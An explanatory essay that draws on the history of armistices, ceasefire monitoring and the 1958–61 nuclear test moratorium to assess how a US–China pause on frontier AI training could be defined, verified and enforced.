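# What the history of monitoring ceasefires and armistices implies for an AI pause between rival states

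## What would a pause on frontier AI between rival states involve?

An AI pause is an agreed, temporary halt to training or research that would produce artificial intelligence above a set level of capability. It concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Supporters worry most that developers will build systems they cannot control, and many also fear what governments or criminals could do with such systems. American companies lead and Chinese companies are some months behind, so most proposals start from an agreement between the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They assume that each country will suspect the other of hiding chips.

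### How developers build a frontier model

A model is a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Training adjusts these weights. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, divides training into two stages. Pretraining uses a mass of text to produce a raw model that predicts text well. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a useful assistant. Developers call the work that follows pretraining "post-training".

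Engineers count all this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that the field uses as a standard of comparison, performs at most about a thousand trillion operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Frontier models take more operations than that, so developers connect tens of thousands of chips in a data centre and run them for weeks or months. "Compute" means this computing power, whether measured in chips or operations.

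Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run in its records, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One of the biggest data centres, which Amazon operates for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. At full capacity, it could in principle repeat the Grok 4 run in under nine days. Lee (2025) calculates that by the end of 2025 the largest data centre could repeat the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, more than 20 times a month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

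According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running the finished model, which is called inference, takes only a few. The weights of the best openly available models come to about one terabyte. Proposals for a pause concentrate on training mainly because a rival state can hope to find the site of a large training run, while a finished model fits on a portable drive.

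However, the training run that produces a named model uses only a small part of a developer's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with use that year split roughly evenly between serving users and doing research and training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The sample is only three companies, and the figures measure spending rather than computing operations, but the pattern held for firms of very different sizes in two countries.

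### How capability grows without a bigger run

Those experiments matter for a pause because they yield better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less compute. The estimates Barnett collects for this saving range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the low rate, and in under fourteen months at the high one. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design used in today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven by itself.

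A developer can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, as "reasoning" models do. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw compute grew 2.6-fold. So even if every model were frozen, the amount of work those models could do would keep rising.

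So the size of a training run is a loose guide to how capable the resulting model is. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that observers did not rate Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays company statements that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning. That is a fifth of the Grok 4 figure.

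### Four obligations under one name

People use the word "pause" for at least four different promises, and the differences decide what an inspector would have to look for.

A ceiling on training compute forbids any single run above a set number of FLOP. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. Further training of existing models may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. These limits are strict, given that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Grok 4 took about five hundred times the 10²⁴ limit. To keep anyone from secretly reaching the ceiling, the draft also bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen such chips would need two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations.

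Under a ceiling on the size of training runs, companies could still serve their models and safety researchers could still study them, but the search for better algorithms would also continue. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore argues that a ceiling alone would not pause AI development, even if it were set below the size of today's runs.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different sort of ceiling in November 2026. Individual developers would each promise not to pass a given level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version worth having but weaker than other options, partly because developers could game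 the measure. Pachocki had already conceded that the measure misses advances outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much it misses. Among openly available reasoning models with equal perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose about half as fast as the best scores among open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' closed models, capping pretraining would at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov thinks it far from certain that it does hold.

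A halt to capability research would restrict the development of new ideas. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that progress depends on compute, algorithms and data, so if only one is limited, advances in the other two can make up the difference. The experiments needed to develop new algorithms can be very small. Around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, which is below the draft agreement's 16-chip threshold. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, and finding out which ones fail takes experiments large enough to detect. A compute ceiling and a research ban therefore reinforce each other, and the draft agreement contains both.

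Under a research halt, companies such as OpenAI could still sell access to existing models, and engineers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Safety research would have to continue, since the draft lists a mature science of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Scher does not try to draw the line between permitted and forbidden research. That line matters because a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

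A slowdown lets capability grow, but at a pace that governments choose. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, would restrict the use of AI systems to design their own successors, which they regard as the most dangerous path, and would limit the abilities that post-training may improve. Training for safety, and for narrow scientific uses such as medicine, could stay on a permitted list. A slowdown costs industry less than a halt, but Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same monitoring apparatus as stopping it. If anything, inspection is harder, because inspectors have to judge the purpose of a training run as well as measure its size.

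A duty to declare large training runs is hardly a pause. Each side tells the other what it is training, where and on how many chips, and then keeps training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements and found that five included reporting of compute use, as one measure among many. Scher and colleagues would also start with transparency and add the prohibitions later. Declarations are still useful because they give inspectors a list to check.

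Today's AI services could continue under any of these arrangements, subject to two conditions from Barnett. First, monitors must be able to tell training from inference. If states did not trust the monitoring, they might as a last resort switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, which would also shut down the services. Second, nobody can have already trained a model capable of causing a catastrophe, or of doing the research that leads to one. Running such a model would be dangerous, so a pause that began after one existed would have to restrict even the small clusters that can run it, and would be much more intrusive than an earlier pause.

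### Two states or many

A pause between the United States and China alone would cover most of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. A deal between two parties is also simpler. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a two-party deal called "Plan A", from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute and safety research continues.

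A pause is difficult because developers outside it can catch up. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both powers paused without wider enforcement, the next contender would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their draft starts with a council of two, each with a veto, and then draws in other countries by offering access to AI infrastructure and, where that fails, imposing economic sanctions. Finke considers an intermediate case in which China and the members of NATO sign but some less capable states stay out.

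Some of those other states matter because they make the chips or the tools behind them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only producer of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only suppliers of the specialised memory, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. China has no substitute on that scale. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Any pause that tracks new chips from the factory onwards needs cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Taiwan's part would be delicate because Beijing claims the island.

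Other states matter because they host data centers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* adds up announced projects of a gigawatt or more, which total about 5 gigawatts each in the United Arab Emirates and India, 4 in South Korea, and between 2.5 and 3.6 in each of Canada, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Developers may never build some of these. Host and transit countries can also make chips harder to count, as Malaysia already shows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a mismatch that Epoch AI finds consistent with large-scale chip smuggling. In a pause between two states, chips that go unrecorded in this way would appear in neither state's declaration.

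Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel. A pause would go further. Both states would stop together while each suspected the other of using the time to get ahead, as armies have done for centuries. A ceasefire is an agreed stop to fighting, often local or short. An armistice is a formal agreement between belligerents that suspends military operations without settling the dispute. Both have usually needed monitoring, which means collecting information about what the parties do, and verification, which means judging from that information whether a party is complying. Soldiers and diplomats have tried to do this work in Korea, the Middle East, Indochina and Ukraine, often under agreements that broke down anyway.

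## How does an armistice differ from a treaty or a moratorium?

Generals can sign an armistice, it can take effect within hours, and a serious breach can free the other side to resume fighting at once. The basic rules come from a code of land warfare that a peace conference at The Hague adopted in 1899 and a second conference revised in 1907. The National Security Archive's *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land*, the official American text of the 1907 version, has six short articles on armistices.

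### The Hague rules

Under Article 36, an armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement. If the parties set no end date, either may resume fighting at any time, provided it warns the enemy as the armistice requires. Article 37 distinguishes a general armistice, which covers both states' forces everywhere, from a local one, which covers certain units within a fixed radius. Under Article 38, troops must receive official notice in good time, and they stop fighting as soon as they receive it or on an agreed date. Article 39 lets the parties decide what contact civilians may have across the lines.

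The last two articles deal with breaches. If one party seriously violates the armistice, the other may denounce it (formally end it) and, in urgent cases, resume fighting immediately (Article 40). If private persons break the terms on their own initiative, the injured party may demand only punishment of the offenders and, if necessary, compensation (Article 41).

The code defines neither "serious" nor "urgency". Levie (1956), in *The Nature and Scope of the Armistice Agreement*, thought this left much to the injured party's discretion. He suggested that negotiators, who had mostly avoided the subject, state in each agreement which clauses are so important that breaking them would count as serious or urgent.

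Levie also explains that an armistice does not end the state of war, as the US Supreme Court held of the 1918 armistice. Egypt relied on this rule to keep blocking Israeli trade through the Suez Canal after the armistice of 1949. The UN Security Council called on Egypt to lift the blockade in 1951, but Levie thought the Council was trying to defuse a dangerous situation, not to change the rule. Lawyers long disagreed about what else the parties could do during an armistice. Some held that a side could do nothing that the enemy would have wanted to prevent, and could have prevented, had the fighting continued. Under the modern rule, each side may do whatever the text does not forbid.

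### What the UN Charter changed

In 1907 a state could still lawfully choose to go to war. The UN Charter of 1945 prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and lawyers disagree about whether this limits the right to resume fighting after a ceasefire. Peter Konchak, a US Army lawyer, sets out the positions in the Lieber Institute's *Ceasefire in International Armed Conflict* (2024). Yoram Dinstein holds that the old rule survives, so a party to an open-ended ceasefire may resume fighting at will after giving notice. Christopher Greenwood holds that such a ceasefire brings the prohibition back into force, so a party may resume fighting only in self-defence.

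Konchak takes a middle position on when fighting may resume. Article 36 relies on the armistice to set terms for giving warning, and modern ceasefires tend not to include them. Without such terms, he argues, a party that promised in good faith to stop fighting cannot simply start again, but it may do so after a serious violation, even one that falls short of an armed attack.

Konchak's best evidence is Iraq, which the 1991 ceasefire required to destroy its weapons of mass destruction and admit UN inspectors. Members of the American-led coalition used force in 1993 and 1998 over violations that included failures to disarm. In 1992 the UN's legal counsel had accepted that a serious enough violation could remove the basis for the ceasefire, but said that the Security Council had to make that finding. Konchak reads the dispute before the 2003 invasion as one over who could declare a serious breach.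 Many states rejected the American and British legal case, so the precedent is weaker than the coalition's practice alone suggests.

### Who signs, and for how long

The Korean armistice shows that an armistice needs little formality. Two generals, Nam Il for the North Korean and Chinese side and William Harrison for the United Nations Command, signed it at 10 a.m. on 27 July 1953. The text in the USC US-China Institute's *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953) requires the commanders to stop all fighting within twelve hours, and its preamble describes the terms as purely military. The commanders could only recommend that their governments hold a political conference within three months to settle the remaining questions.

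The agreement has no end date and remains in effect until the two sides amend it or replace it with a political settlement. Responsibility for it passes to each signatory's "successors in command". More than seventy years later, no peace treaty has replaced it. Levie found that none of the major armistices since the Second World War set a fixed term or required ratification, the further step by which a state formally consents to be bound. Earlier armistices often had a fixed term. The Malmö armistice of 1848 between Prussia and Denmark ran for seven months and renewed itself unless one side gave a month's notice.

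The table compares usual practice, to which there are many exceptions.

| | Ceasefire | Armistice | Peace treaty | Arms-control treaty | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Commanders or governments | Commanders or envoys with full powers | Governments | Governments | Often nobody; each government makes its own statement |
| Ratification | No | Rarely, in modern practice | Usually | Usually | No |
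| How fast it starts | Hours or days | Hours or days | Usually on ratification | Usually on ratification; 66 days after signature for the 1963 test ban | On the date each state declares |
| How long it runs | Often briefly, sometimes without a term | For a set term or until a settlement | Permanently | For a set term or without limit, often with a right to withdraw | For as long as each state chooses |
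| What it freezes | Fighting | Fighting, and often positions and reinforcements | Nothing; it ends the war | The weapons or activities it lists | The activity each state names |
| Who monitors | The parties, sometimes with observers | Joint or neutral commissions | The parties, sometimes with outside observers | National intelligence, inspectors or both | National intelligence |
| What a breach allows | Resumption after a serious violation, though lawyers dispute the limits | Denunciation if serious; resumption at once if urgent | Suspension or termination under Article 60; force only as the Charter permits | Suspension or termination under Article 60 | Resumption, with no legal test to pass |

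Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies to a "material breach", meaning an unjustified rejection of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty is between two states, the injured state may suspend or terminate all or part of it. If there are more parties, the others must agree unanimously to end the treaty, although a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its own obligations, a rule suited to disarmament. A state that invokes a breach must give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

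Armistices and treaties also differ when their texts don't specify how they end. Under Article 36 of the Hague Regulations, either side can end an armistice that has no fixed term by giving notice. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, which Finke quotes in discussing how an AI agreement might end, a party generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

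### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

A moratorium does not require an agreed text. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for nearly three years without one. They had carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Public alarm about fallout had grown since 1954, when an American explosion in the Pacific was almost twice as powerful as predicted and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

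The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed from the start about whether a halt to nuclear testing needed inspectors. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, a history of the negotiations, quotes the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, arguing in 1956 that nobody could test in secret, so a ban would enforce itself. President Eisenhower replied that only the largest explosions were certain to be detected in a country that large.

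In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests, but would "naturally be free" to resume if the other nuclear powers did not stop too. The other powers kept testing. That summer, scientists from both blocs designed a monitoring network in Geneva, with 170 to 180 posts on land and ten on ships. They expected it to detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection.

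The day after the Geneva experts finished, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would then renew the halt one year at a time if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was progressing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried through last tests in September and October. The talks opened on 31 October, but the Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November. Eisenhower, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, kept the American halt in place "for the time being" and warned that he might reconsider. The Soviet tests had stopped, and the moratorium took hold without a signed agreement.

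The inspection talks soon stalled. Moscow wanted a veto over inspections and wanted the host country to supply most of the staff at each post. American scientists produced new data suggesting that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had believed. Burr and Montford say this conclusion was mistaken, but it hardened the American demand for inspection visits. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had still come close to a partial ban, though they had not settled the number of inspections or the length of a halt on small underground tests. Then on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of a deal at that month's Paris summit disappeared.

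Commitments to the nuclear testing moratorium were already weakening. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower declared that the United States would be free to resume testing from the end of 1959, although it would announce any decision to do so first. It would also continue weapons research and laboratory experiments. Khrushchev promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, carried out four tests between February 1960 and April 1961. In May 1961 Moscow warned that further French tests might compel it to resume its own.

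The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department were urging the new president, John F. Kennedy, to end the halt in nuclear testing. Khrushchev acted before Kennedy did, and Soviet radio announced on the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, that Soviet tests would resume. American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand, and officials were already drafting a reply, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet Union set off the first explosion on 1 September, although neither the United States nor Britain had tested during the halt and France had stopped in April.

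In a televised address, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had exploded more than 40 devices over two months, one with a force of 58 megatons, after preparing in secret for many months. The United States had resumed underground testing within about two weeks, but its atmospheric tests would not begin until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet tests began. Kennedy conceded that the Soviet series had not by itself produced superiority, but he feared that a second series might if the West made no further progress.

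Kennedy promised never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium". He also ruled out keeping American laboratories on standby, arguing that good scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen. He said this in a speech defending his decision to test, and he later relaxed his position a little. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963), he paused underground tests during a round of talks and said the country remained ready to resume at any time. Standby was evidently possible for a short pause in a programme that was already running.

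The moratorium lasted 34 months without inspectors, longer than many monitored ceasefires. Moscow ended it openly by announcing that it would resume testing, but it had prepared in secret, which nobody had promised not to do. A halt to large AI training runs would have the same weakness if companies could still build data centres, improve algorithms and plan the next run, because the side that had prepared better would gain most when the halt ended.

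### Three inspections or seven

After the moratorium collapsed, the dispute narrowed to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. American officials had started at 20, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They came down to between eight and ten, and then to seven. The Soviet Union had usually offered three, but withdrew that offer in late 1961. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev reopened the question in a letter of 19 December 1962 but would accept no more than two or three.

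On 1 April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven inspections a year and seven automatic seismic stations, according to an official history at the LBJ Library (2025). The Soviet Union would not accept more than three stations on each nuclear power's territory. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out. But they disagreed about how large an area a team could search, who would serve on it and what kind of tremor would justify sending one, so a compromise on five inspections would not have produced a treaty.

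*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, rather than seismology. Khrushchev also wanted to keep the figure low because, as he wrote in his memoirs, inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

The negotiators reached agreement by dropping the ban on underground tests, which would have required on-site inspections. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, records that 34 US senators backed a partial ban in May. In July Khrushchev proposed a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where each side trusted its own instruments to detect tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. The treaty ended fallout from the three signatories' tests, but underground testing became routine and the arms race continued there.

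### Which form would an AI pause take?

The United States and China are not at war, so a pause between them could not be an armistice. A breach would not normally be an armed attack that justified force under the UN Charter. Each side could still resume its own training, as each side in an armistice may resume fighting. The two governments could borrow an armistice's other features through an executive agreement, which a US president can conclude without the Senate's consent.

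An armistice is attractive because it could let two leaders act quickly. If a dangerous model appeared, they could stop the largest training runs before settling who leads in AI, whether American export controls on chips are fair, or what happens to Taiwan. But an armistice can still take a long time to negotiate. The Korean armistice talks lasted two years, and the armies kept fighting throughout. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty took eight years of argument, mainly about verification, but only 66 days to go from signature to entry into force. Governments could therefore save more time by agreeing on monitoring before a crisis than by bypassing their legislatures during one.

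Making a treaty involves people who could otherwise wreck the agreement later. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and it approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty, accepted it once the White House met their conditions on continued testing and better national monitoring. Those conditions helped the arms race continue through underground testing. An executive agreement would avoid such bargaining, but the next president could drop it more easily.

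Domestic law is a stronger reason to prefer a treaty, or at least legislation alongside an executive agreement. A general can order an army to cease fire, but a president needs legal authority to order a private company to stop training a model, to send in inspectors and to punish refusal. In his model agreement between the United States and China, Daley assumes that national law would bind laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters. He also wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach, much as Levie recommended for armistices seventy years earlier.

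Legal form doesn't clearly explain how long an agreement lasts. The 1953 Korean armistice and the 1963 test ban treaty have both lasted, though only the treaty was ratified. The treaty was also easier to keep because it banned only tests that both sides could already monitor.

The most practical course is probably an executive agreement that stops the largest training runs at once, followed by a treaty. Eisenhower tried something similar when he offered a one-year halt to nuclear testing while diplomats worked out inspections. The diplomats never finished, and the halt outlasted the terms of his offer. An AI version would need to list the preparations it forbids and include some monitoring from the first day, if only at data centres both sides already know about.

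### Private companies and the rule in Article 41

Armies do the fighting in a war, but private companies do most frontier AI training. If the Hague rule on private persons applied to a pause, and an American company secretly trained a model above the limit, China could demand punishment and compensation but could not treat the pause as over. The same would hold for the United States if a Chinese company cheated.

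This exception makes some sense, because one reckless firm should not be able to end an agreement that both governments want to keep. But it would cover most of the activity that the pause exists to stop, and a government could exploit it by deliberately ignoring a favoured company's training runs. Levie describes a safeguard in the US Army's 1956 manual, under which one side may infer that the other government consented to violations if it persistently fails to punish the offenders. That works for repeated shooting across a ceasefire line, because a pattern can emerge. But a single training run might be enough to change the balance between the two states, and fining the company would not reverse that change once someone had copied the weights.

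The 1963 test ban offers a better model. Each party undertakes "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" nuclear explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, so a government that let a company explode a bomb would itself be in breach. The same wording in an AI agreement would make the United States answerable for OpenAI and China for Alibaba, and would give both governments a reason to watch their companies closely.

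Read strictly, though, that wording would let one careless firm in either country put the pause at risk. The drafters could soften it by treating a company's unauthorised run as a serious breach by the state only if the government knew of it, or failed to stop it and share the evidence within a fixed number of days. They could also name the companies. Armistices often mention guerrillas alongside regular troops, because guerrillas may not obey the commander who signed. The Korean text makes each commander responsible for compliance by "all elements of their commands", but a cloud provider is not under anyone's command until a legislature places it there.

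## How does a ceasefire hold when nobody can enforce it?

A ceasefire holds mainly because each side fears that breaking it would lead the other to resume fighting, which Article 40 of the Hague rules allows. No police force stands above the two armies, and the observers who watch them are often unarmed. In *Interstate Peacekeeping* (2004), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna explains how such an arrangement can last and tests the explanation on ceasefires between states since the Second World War.

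### Three conditions for reciprocity

In Fortna's account, ceasefires rest on reciprocity. Both sides stop fighting at the same time, each promises to hold its fire for as long as the other does, and each retaliates in kind if attacked. The prospect of retaliation deters both from attacking.

Reciprocity works only if peace is worth more to each side in the long run than a sudden attack. Each side must also believe that the other intends to keep the peace, or expect to detect a breach early enough to respond before being overrun. Finally, the two sides have to prevent or contain accidents and unauthorised attacks, because if every shot is returned, a patrol that strays over the line can start a battle.

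These conditions are hard to meet just after a war. One side may have stopped fighting only to rebuild its army, and the other will suspect this, so both have reason to react quickly and forcefully to any sign of movement. Leaders who think an incident was a mistake may still find it too dangerous, or too unpopular at home, to ignore. War can therefore resume because one side deliberately attacks, because two nervous governments misread each other, or because of an accident. Fortna thinks a combination is most likely.

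Enemies sometimes keep a truce when this reasoning predicts they would break it. In June 1948 Israel and its Arab neighbours agreed to a four-week truce. Each side could have gained by attacking shortly before it ran out, but both complied until the day it expired.

A pause on AI training would depend on the same conditions, but the second would be harder to meet. An army under fire knows that somebody has broken the ceasefire, but a government would feel no immediate effect when its rival began a forbidden training run, and it might find out only after the rival had started using the finished model.

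### What unarmed monitors add

Fortna uses "peacekeepers" for two kinds of mission. Monitoring missions consist of a few dozen to several hundred unarmed military observers. Peacekeeping forces between states have had about 1,200 to 13,000 lightly armed troops, who usually stand between the two armies. Both need the parties' consent and may use force only in self-defence. They could not stop an army determined to attack, and they would seem unnecessary if both armies meant to comply anyway. They can make a difference when at least one side is unsure whether to keep the peace or whether the other side will.

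Peacekeepers and observers make an attack slightly less attractive. Troops in a buffer zone are physically in the way, and observers may notice preparations for a surprise attack. Observers can also publicise a breach, and the aggressor may then lose diplomatic support, aid or weapons. Kashmir in 1965 is a good test of how much publicity matters. Pakistan sent guerrillas across the ceasefire line, although an open invasion would have been more effective militarily. India was then the first to cross the line openly, and other countries at first blamed India.

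The UN's observers had reported what Pakistan was doing. U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, showed both governments a draft report but decided not to publish it after Pakistan objected, because he put ending the fighting ahead of assigning blame. India lost trust in the UN as a result, so withholding the report did not preserve the UN's reputation for impartiality. Fortna concludes that monitors only occasionally made states worry about world opinion, which she blames on Cold War politics in the Security Council and the UN's reluctance to condemn anyone.

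Monitors are more useful for establishing who broke a ceasefire than for warning of an attack. States rely mostly on their own intelligence for warning, and soldiers who come under fire already know they are being attacked. But an aggressor will usually claim that the other side provoked it, and the victim may struggle to convince anyone else. A neutral investigation can establish who started the fighting. Inspectors in an AI pause would have a harder job, because they would often have to discover a breach before they could judge it. The history of ceasefires offers much less guidance on discovery, since the breaches that observers investigated were seldom secret.

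Consenting to monitors also signals a government's intentions, because a government waiting for a chance to attack will be less willing to admit an intrusive mission than one that wants the peace to last. Fortna writes that governments "can untie their hands, but not in secret." Withdrawing consent warns the other side, but the warning can also bring on war. In 1967, Egypt told UN troops to leave the Sinai, and Israel concluded that an attack was coming and struck first.

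Observers may help most by stopping small incidents from growing. After a skirmish, they can meet the local commanders and arrange for both sides to stop at the same time, so that neither appears to back down. A government can respond to a violation by lodging a formal complaint and waiting for the investigation, instead of ignoring it or retaliating. India and Pakistan, and Israel and its neighbours, used this procedure for years.

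The border between El Salvador and Honduras comes close to an experiment on whether observers help a ceasefire hold, because observers came and went several times. After the two countries fought a short war in 1969, the Organization of American States sent 33 observers and withdrew all but two within six months. Clashes resumed, so it sent observers back. It ended the mission in December 1971, although both governments wanted it to continue, and observers returned after serious fighting broke out in 1976. The border was calmer whenever they were there. However, the organisation sent them when the fighting was at its worst, so some of it might have died down anyway.

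China and Vietnam had no monitors after their 1979 war. Skirmishes along their border grew until, by 1987, they amounted to a second war, which killed about 3,000 people. Nobody can know whether monitors would have prevented it.

### The evidence from 48 ceasefires

Fortna's data cover 48 ceasefires in wars between states that ended between 1946 and 1997. Each case is a ceasefire between one pair of enemies, so the Korean armistice counts four times. Peace counts as having failed when the same two states fight another full-scale war.

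Peacekeepers look harmful in the raw numbers. War resumed in 18 of the 34 cases with peacekeepers (53%) and in 3 of the 14 cases without them (21%).

But peacekeepers were more likely to arrive after wars that ended in a draw, which are also the wars most likely to start again. They never went where one side had destroyed the other or imposed a new government on it, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. Most of the ceasefires without peacekeepers followed a clear victory, such as Britain's over Argentina in 1982, and a beaten state has little reason to fight again soon.

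Fortna's list of cases also shows how much of the gap comes from one region.

| Ceasefires after which war resumed | With peacekeepers | Without peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Arab–Israeli wars | 15 of 17 | 1 of 2 |
| All other wars | 3 of 17 (18%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Total | 18 of 34 (53%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |

Outside the Arab–Israeli wars, the gap nearly disappears even before any statistical adjustment. The July 1948 truce, which lasted three months, counts as five of the failures because Israel was fighting five states.

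To compare ceasefires of similar difficulty, Fortna estimates the hazard of war, which is the risk that war breaks out in a given period if peace has lasted until then. She adjusts for how decisively the war ended, how many people died, how often the two states had clashed before, whether they share a border and how their relative power changed afterwards, among other factors. A hazard ratio compares the risk in two groups that are otherwise alike. A ratio of 2 means a factor doubles the risk at any given time, and 0.75 means it cuts the risk by a quarter.

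Once the model accounts for how difficult each case is, the estimated effect of peacekeepers reverses, from raising the risk of another war to cutting it by more than 85% (a hazard ratio below 0.15). Taken separately, unarmed monitors cut the risk by about 85% and armed forces by about 90%. The number of personnel made no detectable difference.

A ratio of 0.15 is a large effect. In this kind of model, the chance that peace survives to a given date with monitors equals the chance without them raised to the power of the hazard ratio:

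S(with monitors) = S(without monitors)^0.15

If a ceasefire had a 50% chance of lasting ten years without monitors, it would have about a 90% chance with them.

The estimate is less certain than its size suggests. It rests on 21 failures, many of them from the same few conflicts, and 19 of the 48 cases are Arab–Israeli. Fortna adjusts for both problems, but there are still few independent wars to compare. Most indecisive wars got peacekeepers, so the comparison also depends heavily on the few that did not, such as the war between China and Vietnam.

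The study also lacks an instrument, because Fortna could not find a variable that affects whether peacekeepers arrive but has no other connection with how long peace lasts. If diplomats sent missions where they sensed a willingness to stop fighting that her data do not capture, her estimate of the peacekeepers' effect would include the effect of that willingness.

Other errors understate the effect of monitors. The data include several missions that stayed after an earlier war but were no longer doing much, and they don't count peace that lasts after a mission leaves as part of its success. Monitors probably helped, but the 85% figure is too fragile to apply to a different kind of agreement.

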